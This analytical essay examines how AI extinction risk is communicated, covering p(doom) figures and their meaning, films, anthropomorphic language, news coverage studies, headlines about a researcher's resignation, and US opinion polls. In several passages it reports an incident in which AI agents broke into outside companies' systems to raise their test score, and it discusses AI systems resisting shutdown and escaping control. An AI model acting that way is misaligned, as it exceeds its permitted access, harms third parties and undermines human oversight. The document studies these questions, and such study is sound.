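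The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that nobody knows how to build machines smarter than people, so it is baseless to claim that such machines will probably exist by 2030. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by her reasoning nobody could ever have predicted an invention, because anyone who could describe it would already know how to make it. Russell's story offers another answer, since the ancestors of gorillas had no idea how to produce a human, and it happened anyway. But that took millions of years, so the story does not undermine Hattiangadi's doubt about 2030.

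The gorilla comparison shows only that a more intelligent species can end up deciding another's fate. One case can't show how likely that is, and rats, which are less intelligent than gorillas, do very well in cities. Russell himself said the outcome depends on "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us", as quoted in AI and Faith's review of his book.

### What a stated 10% means

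Russell's story gives no probability, so many speakers supply one. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* explains p(doom) to general readers as a nerdy way of expressing the probability that the machines we build will doom our species. People who use the term often have different events and deadlines in mind, even though the notation looks mathematical.

Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put "maybe 20%" on AI making normal life impossible within a year. His estimate covers death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports two group forecasts, one eighty times as high as the other. The lower one appears to come from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament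 with 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and 89 experts. The last column of the table spreads each figure evenly over its period so that they are easier to compare.

| Forecaster | Stated chance | Event | Period | Chance per year if even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris, 2026 | About 20% | AI makes normal life impossible | One year | 20% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 1% |
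| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | 30.5% | AI kills most of humanity | Until 2200 | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | Until 2100 | 0.005% |

The 30.5% sounds three times as alarming as Hubinger's 10%, but if each risk is spread evenly over its period, the yearly risk is only about a fifth as high. The even spread is artificial, since people who expect an intelligence explosion think most of the danger falls within a few years, but it shows why a probability means little without a date. The Irish Times headline, like the Axios report, attaches Hubinger's 10% to Coxon's earlier date. If Hubinger's risk were spread evenly, the chance by 2030 would be only about 4%.

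The meaning of "doom" is no clearer than the deadlines. Samuel Marks of Anthropic warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcomes could be similarly bad. One listener might include a future in which people live comfortably but no longer matter, while another would call that a good result. In Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been exchanged for silicon by 2050, yet puts his p(doom) for that year at zero.

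Even with a clear event and date, a probability of extinction from AI differs in kind from an insurer's estimate of the chance of a house fire. The insurer can work from a base rate, the share of houses that have burned in the past, but AI has never caused an extinction. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a tiny risk, but only for present technology, and the warnings are about future systems.

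Without a base rate, a 10% estimate is a measure of how strongly someone believes something, roughly the odds at which they would bet. If a forecaster answers many questions, outsiders can check whether the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Outsiders can't check forecasts of human extinction this way, because it can happen at most once and nobody would be left to check.

A stated 50% can be even less informative. The researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The reason a coin lands heads half the time is well understood, but somebody might say 50% about AI because strong evidence points both ways, or because they had no evidence and chose the midpoint.

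Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends a method that distinguishes a 50% estimate based on evidence from one that reflects a lack of evidence. The brief, written for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, introduces two measures called belief and plausibility. In the general theory, belief is how far the evidence supports an event, and plausibility is how far the evidence fails to rule it out. For a fair coin landing heads, both are 50%. For an event about which nobody has any evidence, belief is zero and plausibility is 100%. A minister given the second pair of numbers would know to fund research first, which would not be clear from a single figure of 50%.

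Percentages also sound oddly calm. Wennerberg complains that Hubinger reports possible human extinction like a "fun little factoid", while Shlegeris surrounds it with dry qualifiers. In a November lecture reported in The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), Paul Christiano gave no number but told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That is easier to imagine than a percentage, but the claim is just as strong, because AI would have to kill more of them than heart disease does.

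### Should anyone act on the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They describe such estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They argue that a trustworthy probability can come from past cases, as in insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. AI extinction has neither, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. Nobody has shown that AI researchers or professional forecasters have special knowledge that would make their judgement on this question reliable.

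*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) notes that some people who expect superintelligence soon have impressive forecasting records. Those records are a good reason to listen to them about the next few years of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to trust their probability of extinction, because forecasting scores barely distinguish between small probabilities. Forecasters often receive a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where zero is perfect. If an event does not happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001, and someone who gave it 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the first forecaster thought the event was a hundred times more likely.

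Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most worried insiders know little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. An expert on training language models may know no more than the reader about how a pandemic spreads. P(doom) combines the probability that people lose control of an AI system with the probability that everybody then dies, and this lack of knowledge matters more for estimating the second.

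Defenders of the numbers say decisions need some estimate, even a bad one. A government that does nothing about AI has also made a choice. In the invented race game, mutual pausing could beat racing only if the risk of disaster was above 10%, so a player who refuses to estimate the risk and keeps racing acts like one who has put it below 10%. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let others track who has been right about AI progress, which they can't do with words like "serious" or "remote".

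According to *The basic argument for AI safety*, even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify "urgent further investigation" and spending on precautions. One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, so this is hard to dispute if the estimate has some basis. But anyone can assign a 1% chance to any imagined disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, and the reason to treat AI differently has to come from evidence about how the disaster would happen.

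The two critics say in the Knight Institute essay that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, yet they call their forecast of slow change "the median outcome", which is a loose probability judgement. They don't dismiss the danger either. In Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about". Their criticism applies most strongly to treating a single percentage as a finding that could justify drastic laws by itself, and much less to a range presented with the evidence for each end.

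### The films people already know

Many people had imagined the danger long before they heard its probability given as a percentage. The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for a 2019 paper, *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*. They identified four hopes, each with a fear that grows out of it.

| Hope | What people want | Fear | What they get |
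|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Much longer lives | Inhumanity | Loss of their human identity |
| Ease | Freedom from work | Obsolescence | Nobody needs them |
| Gratification | Machines that meet every desire | Alienation | People stop needing each other |
| Dominance | Power over others | Uprising | The machines turn on them |

In this scheme, human insignificance belongs under obsolescence and loss of control under uprising. This explains why the two claims appeal to different people, since a worker who dreads obsolescence and a general who dreads an uprising started from different hopes. The race also fits the scheme well, as a pursuit of dominance that may end in an uprising. Gradual disempowerment fits less well, because people lose control without anything like a revolt. They hand over one task after another because it is easier, so the loss begins with the hope of ease.

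Fiction has covered obsolescence too. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, machines do the work, and most people have food and housing but are miserable. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", people stop having children once robots have made them unnecessary, and the robots later kill them. The more famous films are about uprisings, though, because a hero fighting a robot is easier to dramatize than people's falling share of national income.

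A speaker who mentions *The Terminator* (1984) can skip most of the explanation, because nearly everyone knows that its defence computer, Skynet, becomes self-aware, sees humans as a threat and tries to exterminate them. *AI's "No Fate" Future* (Siegler, 2026), a column on the September extinction warnings, takes its title from the sequel. In that film the phrase means that people can still change the future, so the story is less fatalistic than its reputation, and a campaigner could use it for that reason.

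But the plot also includes things the argument doesn't need, such as consciousness, hatred and metal skeletons. Russell has written that the problem is not the Hollywood robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans. Even so, *IEEE Spectrum* illustrated Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* with a robot hand holding a human skull. A reader who finds that picture silly may never read the argument. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline". Viewers who rated warnings moment by moment in dial tests also brought up films themselves.

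Krikke argues that 1980s films shaped Western fears more than the realities of machine learning did. The films may well have shaped how people picture the danger, but Butler, Turing and Wiener expressed the fear earlier, and an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Krikke also misremembers his main example, the 1983 film *WarGames*. He says that its computer heads for nuclear war because its only winning move is mutual annihilation. In the film, the computer plays out every version of the war, finds that nobody wins, and stops. Until then it resembles Wiener's military machine, which follows its instructions without hating anyone, so *WarGames* would illustrate most warnings better than *The Terminator* does.

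A review in The Next Web of Russell's book said warnings of a robot apocalypse were very easy to dismiss because nearly all the leading researchers thought AI as capable as a person was at least half a century away. Many of them have since changed their minds, so sceptics who relied on their forecasts need another reason to dismiss the warnings.

### "Wants" and "decides"

Even a speaker who avoids talking about robots will probably say that an AI system "wants" something. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains why people so easily describe things as if they had minds. People who watch an animation of moving triangles and circles describe a chase, with fear and an escape. Grammar encourages the habit, because a verb like "says" presents its subject as a speaker. Decades of science fiction have strengthened it, and AI systems that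 produce fluent text make it even harder to resist.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of talking under certain conditions. Someone playing against a chess program predicts its moves best by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen, even though nobody believes it has feelings about the piece. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and adopting it implies nothing about what happens inside the machine.

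In the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, and doing so helped their score. Saying that they "wanted" a higher score adds a prediction that they would have looked for another way in if somebody had blocked the first. A security engineer needs that prediction, and later tests can check it. The word may also suggest that the agents felt something, or that they would pursue the same aim outside the test, but the incident does not show either.

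The word "decided" creates a different problem because it draws attention away from the people who set up the test and chose what to reward. Freire and colleagues cite research in which describing AI as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided blame between the system and its creators. A company might therefore like the sentence "the agents decided to attack", since it could shift blame from the company to the system.

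Krikke objects that moving from "the model found a clever way to maximize reward" to "the model wants power" confuses optimization with desire. He is right that these are different, but an AI's lack of desire does little to protect people from it. A chess program can capture its opponent's queen without wanting anything. Krikke himself calls for compulsory safety audits and legal liability.

Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand when a speaker makes their scope clear and doesn't go from describing what a system does to claiming what it is like inside. Their more careful phrasing, in which researchers "observe that the outputs of ChatGPT reach a score", would not work in a television interview. A simpler check is to replace the mental verb with a description of behaviour and see whether a warning remains. "AI will want to stay switched on" becomes "a system pursuing almost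 any goal does better if nobody switches it off, so training may produce one that resists", which is longer and duller but still a warning. The claim that AI will come to resent us fails this check because it says nothing beyond the resentment itself.

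## How news coverage presents the warnings

Many people first learned of Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings from a news report, after a journalist had decided which sentence to quote, whom to ask for comment and whether the story was about extinction, two companies or a race. Critics have accused journalists both of ignoring such warnings and of dwelling on them too much, and researchers can test both complaints by counting how often the warnings appear in coverage. In May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, CNN (2023) complained that the news media were not echoing the experts' alarm "with similar urgency". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that dystopian depictions have far outweighed utopian ones. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies news and technology at Northwestern University, told Freethink that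 the public was getting a "Hollywood-ification" of AI.

### How a content analysis works

In a content analysis, researchers turn many articles into counts that other people can check. They choose outlets, dates and search terms, then write a codebook that defines each frame precisely enough for different people to apply it the same way. For example, they might count an article as using a loss-of-control frame if it describes AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop, but not if it only describes a chatbot giving wrong answers. Two or more coders then read the same sample separately and compare their results, because counting a frame is of little use if trained readers can't agree on which articles contain it.

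Suppose two coders, A and B, each read the same 100 articles.

| | B finds the frame | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds the frame | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| A does not | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

They agree on 85 articles, but they would have agreed on many by luck. If A had picked 28 articles at random and B had picked 27, both would find the frame in about 7.6% of articles (0.28 × 0.27) and both would miss it in about 52.6% (0.72 × 0.73). Chance alone would therefore produce about 60% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

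kappa = (0.850 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch labelled values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but admitted that their boundaries were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis, is stricter. For alpha, his own similar measure, he asks for at least 0.80 and accepts values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. The example would fail his test. The coders' totals in the table are almost the same, 28 and 27, but they agreed on only 20 of the 35 articles that at least one of them marked. The rough share is usable, but comparing two newspapers would be risky until the coders had tightened the definition.

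Raw agreement is especially misleading when a frame is rare. If one coder finds a frame in 5 of 100 articles and the other marks "no" for all 100 without reading them, they agree on 95% of the articles, but kappa is zero.

In many recent studies, a language model labels most of the articles, and researchers check its work against a sample that people have labeled. They often report an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of articles the model gave a label that deserved it with the share of articles deserving the label that the model found.

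### How much of the coverage concerns loss of control

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and sort the effects by type. Existential risk, which they defined to include extinction, loss of control and AI systems working against human interests, appeared in 7.2% of those articles, or just under 3% of all the articles collected. About half of the 16,312 covered societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception.

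The 7.2% figure is a rough estimate. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on a test sample (alpha 0.97), but GPT-4o's labels matched theirs much less closely (average F1 of 0.60 across all categories). If, for example, GPT-4o wrongly labelled a third of the articles it marked as existential and missed a tenth of the genuine ones, the true share would be about 5%. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles on their list because of paywalls, sign-up walls and dead links, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

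*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second paper by the same three researchers, covers six countries and gives a larger figure. It places 20.0% of the American articles on AI's harms under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", but this category combines loss of control with everyday failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to get around. GPT-4o sorted effects into this study's broad categories far more accurately than into the first paper's narrower ones, with an F1 of 0.90. Researchers seem to have to choose between a narrow category that the model identifies unreliably and a broad one that it identifies well but that is a poor measure of how much coverage concerns loss of control.

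Neither paper separately counts the claim that people will become insignificant, and parts of the claim fall under several categories. The six-country study groups economic harms with inequality and environmental damage, in a category that 37.3% of the American articles mention. It puts loss of human agency under human–computer interaction, the rarest category, at 9.3% across the six countries. The 37.3% figure would greatly overstate how often readers encounter the claim, because an article about layoffs at a call centre need not suggest that people will stop mattering to the economy.

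Studies of particular countries suggest that journalists mostly write about the present. In Sweden, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), most articles contained no core argument about risk. After ChatGPT appeared, articles about long-term risk became more common, but articles about short-term risk increased more. One of the articles about long-term risk accused AI companies of playing "Russian roulette". Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American dailies took a cautious tone but concentrated on everyday uses and current effects rather than speculative futures.

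Older counts are lower still. *Contending Frames*, a 2021 brief by Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues for the Georgetown centre CSET, covers 7.9 million articles from American sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It tracks four frames: international or commercial competition, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences. The killer-robots frame, whose search terms included "existential risk" and "human control", occurred 480 times, or in about 0.4% of the AI articles.

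The CSET team's search found none of the four frames in more than 95% of the articles, many of which were plain financial reports. These articles were not all neutral, though. The team searched for set words and phrases, some of which had to appear within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it could have missed articles that described people losing control of a machine in other words. A report on a chip company's profits also has a frame in Entman's sense, since it presents AI as a matter for investors.

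On these figures, CNN's complaint was closer to the truth than Freethink's, at least for loss of control. That subject probably made up no more than a few per cent of AI coverage up to the autumn of 2024, when the data from Allaham and colleagues end. The share may well have risen since, because OpenAI's agents have now broken into other people's computers.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published from six months before ChatGPT's launch to six months after it. The share of articles containing language about danger rose fairly modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%, but the number of AI articles rose from 132 a month to 842. (The paper's abstract describes this as a tenfold rise, though the counts come to a little over six.) The number of articles with some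 mention of danger therefore rose from about 50 a month to about 377, and most of that increase came from the greater volume of AI news rather than a darker tone.

Much of this danger was fraud, deepfakes and cheating in exams. Two coders classified 400 sentences to see what else it included. Between the two periods, the share of sentences in which AI posed a broad or unspecified threat rose from 13% to 28% according to one coder and from 16% to 30.5% according to the other. On the main question, whether AI was the source of the danger, Ryazanov and colleagues report raw agreement above 75%, with further details in an appendix. If agreement were exactly 75%, kappa for the later sentences would be near 0.5, which is poor. The direction of the change is still more trustworthy than either coder's percentages, because both coders found that the share roughly doubled.

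Coverage varies somewhat with an outlet's political leaning. In the 27-country data, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. When American outlets wrote about AI safety and failures, right-leaning ones tended to describe extinction or losing control of civilization, while left-leaning ones described unreliable products.

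Content analysis cannot show that coverage changed anyone's mind, because researchers who use it study articles, not readers. Even if readers of right-leaning outlets turned out to be more afraid of AI, the coverage might not be the cause. They might have been afraid already and chosen outlets that matched their views, or editors might have noticed what their readers clicked on. To find out whether coverage changes opinions, researchers would have to give different people different articles and compare their opinions afterwards.

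### Whether American coverage is unusually gloomy

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They asked two language models to state each article's moral in a sentence, as one might for a fable, and to reduce it to a few keywords. Morals about skepticism, risk, exploitation and greed were more typical of North American articles, while those about development, prosperity and cooperation were more typical of the other regions. Articles with a cautionary moral were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America.

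North American news organizations' more negative coverage of AI seems to reflect their negativity in general more than a distinctively American fear of AI. Piper and Pearman also analysed 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. In North America, 40.8% of those were negative, compared with 33.1% of the articles about AI. In the other three regions, only 13% to 15% of AI articles were negative. Once Piper and Pearman took the general negativity of each article into account, the 15.1-point gap shrank to 5.0 points.

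That adjustment may go too far. A cautionary moral often makes an article sound negative, so removing the negativity also removes some of the caution. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. The choice of outlets is a bigger worry, because English-language news organizations in China or the Middle East may cover AI quite differently from the ones most people there read. The data also end in September 2024.

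Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk's share of reported harms was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% in each, and lowest in Africa. The percentage excludes articles that report no harm, so Middle Eastern coverage can have a high figure and still be hopeful overall.

Critical coverage may not do much to help people who want a pause. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises an analysis of coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found more tension and uncertainty than simple hype, but also a recurring discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability". Readers of such coverage might become quite worried about AI and still conclude that nobody could stop it.

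### Who gets quoted

Companies have long prompted AI news stories and supplied many of the sources. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2018 study of British media linked nearly 60% of articles to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. More recently, the researcher Felix Simon said that journalists tend to take AI developers' claims at face value, according to Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*.

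The academics who appear are often the same few. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of American and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space, and women made up 6% of the experts. In another sample they mention, one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles. In the CSET data, Elon Musk appeared more often than anyone else in articles with the killer-robots frame. AI companies made up 32% of the organizations mentioned in those articles, universities 10% and non-governmental organizations 5%.

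Reliance on industry sources usually makes AI sound better. Vicsek and colleagues found that the tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. But relying on insiders can also make coverage more frightening when those insiders are alarmed. A reporter who repeats a company's sales claim without checking it may do the same with its researcher's estimate of the risk of human extinction.

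### One resignation, many headlines

Reports of Coxon's resignation in September 2026 can be compared because they cover the same warning. In his most quoted sentence, he attributed the belief that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade to "the people building AI". He added that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose more sensible-sounding words for the press.

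Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* attributes the belief to Coxon himself, in a headline where he "says 'AI could kill us all by end of decade'". The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg report, leaves out of its headline both who holds the belief and the date. Coxon presumably shares the belief, so neither headline is badly wrong about him, but his testimony about what his colleagues fear is a bigger story than his own fear, and a sceptic would check that testimony by asking the colleagues. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* stays closest to the post, with a headline in which AI builders "fear" the outcome.

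Two outlets gave Associated Press reports very different headlines. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) doesn't mention death. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says Coxon quit "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". He split those three years between OpenAI and Anthropic and spent only four months at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Mint also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to win would do later, which is hard to reconcile with Fortune's headline about what he saw.

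Smaller changes of wording also matter. The Straits Times' headline *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) changed "gambling with our lives" to "playing with our lives", which suggests carelessness. A gambler may know the odds and bet anyway, which is what Coxon had accused Anthropic of doing. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's headline, *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, mentions the companies' conduct but not extinction. In Entman's terms, its readers first learn of a cause and a moral judgement, while readers of The National first learn of a problem.

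The reports also differ below the headline. The table compares Axios' report on the extinction debate with Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates, and The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

| | Axios | Khaleej Times | The Indian Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with | The odds of human extinction | A resignation over a race to superintelligence | Companies moving too quickly |
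| People quoted or cited | Coxon, Hubinger and other well-known figures in AI | Coxon | Coxon and three anonymous social media users |
| Probabilities | From 10% to 25% | None | None |
| Remedy | A senator's proposed ban on superintelligence | Agreements to slow down, perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | A user's complaint that Coxon offers no solution |

Only Axios gives probabilities, and they measure different things. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% is for human extinction, while Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly". Axios explains that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty. It then compares Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who announces a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison shows why outsiders were shocked, and "next generation" preserves Hubinger's point that today's models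 are not the main danger. However, Boeing's head of safety would have a base rate to work from, which Hubinger does not.

Khaleej Times gives the fullest account of what Coxon wanted. It reports that he ended by saying he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination", and that he thought the July attack might make American laboratories more willing to sign agreements. This makes the complaint in The Indian Express about "zero solutions" rather puzzling. None of the three reports quotes a researcher who thinks the danger is small, so readers had to judge the warning without the best case against it.

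Coxon later told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. International Business Times included this remark in its article but not in its headline. However, Coxon also told *The Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Together, the two remarks describe his view much better than "AI could kill us all" does, though a short headline could hardly have held both.

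### What starts a burst of coverage

Researchers had left AI companies with warnings before, but none had this effect. An analysis in Fortune (2026) attributes the difference to the public mood. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, most people were still astonished by ChatGPT, and data centres weren't a political issue. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, much of the public saw the company's troubles as boardroom drama. By September 2026, many Americans were already angry about AI for other reasons, which Axios lists as jobs, power bills and data centres.

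This is plausible but hard to test, because there have been so few resignations and they also differed in other ways. No senior colleague made a public admission like Hubinger's after the earlier ones, and journalists covering Coxon's forecast could also point to the July attack, which had already happened.

Earlier bursts of coverage also followed events. Imbrie and colleagues note that the killer-robots frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active. They suggest that a smaller rise in 2017 may have come from *Slaughterbots*, a viral short film about autonomous weapons. In the data from Ryazanov and colleagues, the largest burst followed the launch of a chatbot. Such events can put danger in the news without changing how likely people are to lose control of AI, so the number of articles is a poor guide to whether the evidence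 has changed.

This dependence on events makes it especially hard to cover the claim that humans will become insignificant. Gradual disempowerment may not include a day when people visibly lose their influence, whereas a break-in has a date and a victim. The journalist Charlie Warzel told Straight Arrow that a healthy press needs to focus on what is possible now, not on hypotheticals. That is good advice for reporting on a company's promises, but applied strictly, it would keep a slow loss of influence out of the news until it was well under way, unless reporters looked for signs of it in ordinary stories, such as a government that no longer bothers to negotiate with a striking union.

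## How many people worry, and how question wording changes the answer

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and human extinction since at least 2023, and their results seem hard to reconcile. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53% of American adults considered it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity. In June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to a poll for the magazine *The Argument* reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

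Public opinion probably did not swing that far in a year, since someone could honestly give different answers to the three polls without changing her mind. If she believed there was a 10% chance that AI would one day kill everybody, she wouldn't think extinction was likely, so she would belong to neither the 53% nor the 27%. But she might well tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, because a 10% chance of everyone dying is terrifying.

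### What the three questions measure

The Quinnipiac University Poll measured how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Concern depends on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is, so some respondents may say they are very concerned about extinction mainly to convey that it would be terrible. The statement is also easy to agree with, because something that could potentially threaten survival may never do any harm.

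Yahoo/YouGov asked how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity". That is a stronger claim, but the question set no time limit, so someone who expects the disaster in 500 years should also answer "likely". Respondents also could not choose "not sure", which 18% chose when YouGov's *AI* (2026) offered it on a similar question. "Somewhat likely" is an easy choice for people without a firm opinion who have to pick something. In the October poll, 34% chose it, while only 20% chose "very likely".

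*The Argument*'s 27% is closer to that firmer 20% than to the full 53%. Its question was also narrower because it was about extinction, and a catastrophe that left a few million survivors could destroy humanity in the ordinary sense without making it extinct.

The choice of sample probably explains little of the difference. *The Argument* polled registered voters, while the other two polls covered all adults. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an American campaign group, 63% of all adults and 66% of registered voters said people could use AI in dangerous ways in the next few years. If voters are slightly more worried than other people, *The Argument* should have found more worry than the other polls, not less.

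Timing may explain part of the 73%, because Quinnipiac published its poll after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. But answers to Quinnipiac's broader question about AI hardly changed. In March, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*), and in September 53% did.

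### The main polls side by side

*Politico*'s poll in September 2026 used another scale, asking people to rate the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. The woman with the 10% estimate could reasonably have called it significant or moderate. In the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

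One survey in the table needs more caution. The Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) in the same month as its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Respondents read short descriptions of the key terms before they answered.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | September 2025, 2,000 adults | Could AI be used dangerously, for example to develop weapons or blackmail users? | 63% yes |
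| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until proven safe, or never |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | March–April 2026, 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
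| *The Argument*, in Jain | May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| *Politico*, in The Express Tribune | September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | September 2026, US adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 2026, US adults | Safe development or staying ahead? | 73% safe development |
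| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, US adults | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | October 2026, US adults | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 8 in 10 extremely or very important |

The share of people giving the strongest answer varies less between polls than the total share who worry. In *Politico*'s poll 17% were almost certain of destruction, in Yahoo/YouGov 20% called it very likely, and in the spring 2026 YouGov poll 18% were very concerned. So perhaps one American in five is firmly worried whatever the wording, while another third or more will express some worry if the question makes it easy. Quinnipiac's poll is an exception, with 38% very concerned.

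Even the emphatic answers may not be carefully thought-out forecasts. Someone who thinks the destruction of humanity is almost certain is far more pessimistic than Hubinger, who works on the problem for a living. Some respondents may have chosen the answer that best expressed their dislike of AI.

The Yahoo/YouGov poll contains direct evidence that many people have no settled view. Respondents judged five predictions, and a majority called each one likely. For example, 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it, so at least 24% must have said both. The two predictions don't strictly contradict each other, since Wiener showed that people can lose control of a machine that isn't cleverer than they are, but few respondents were probably thinking of that distinction. Many probably found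 each prediction plausible as they read it.

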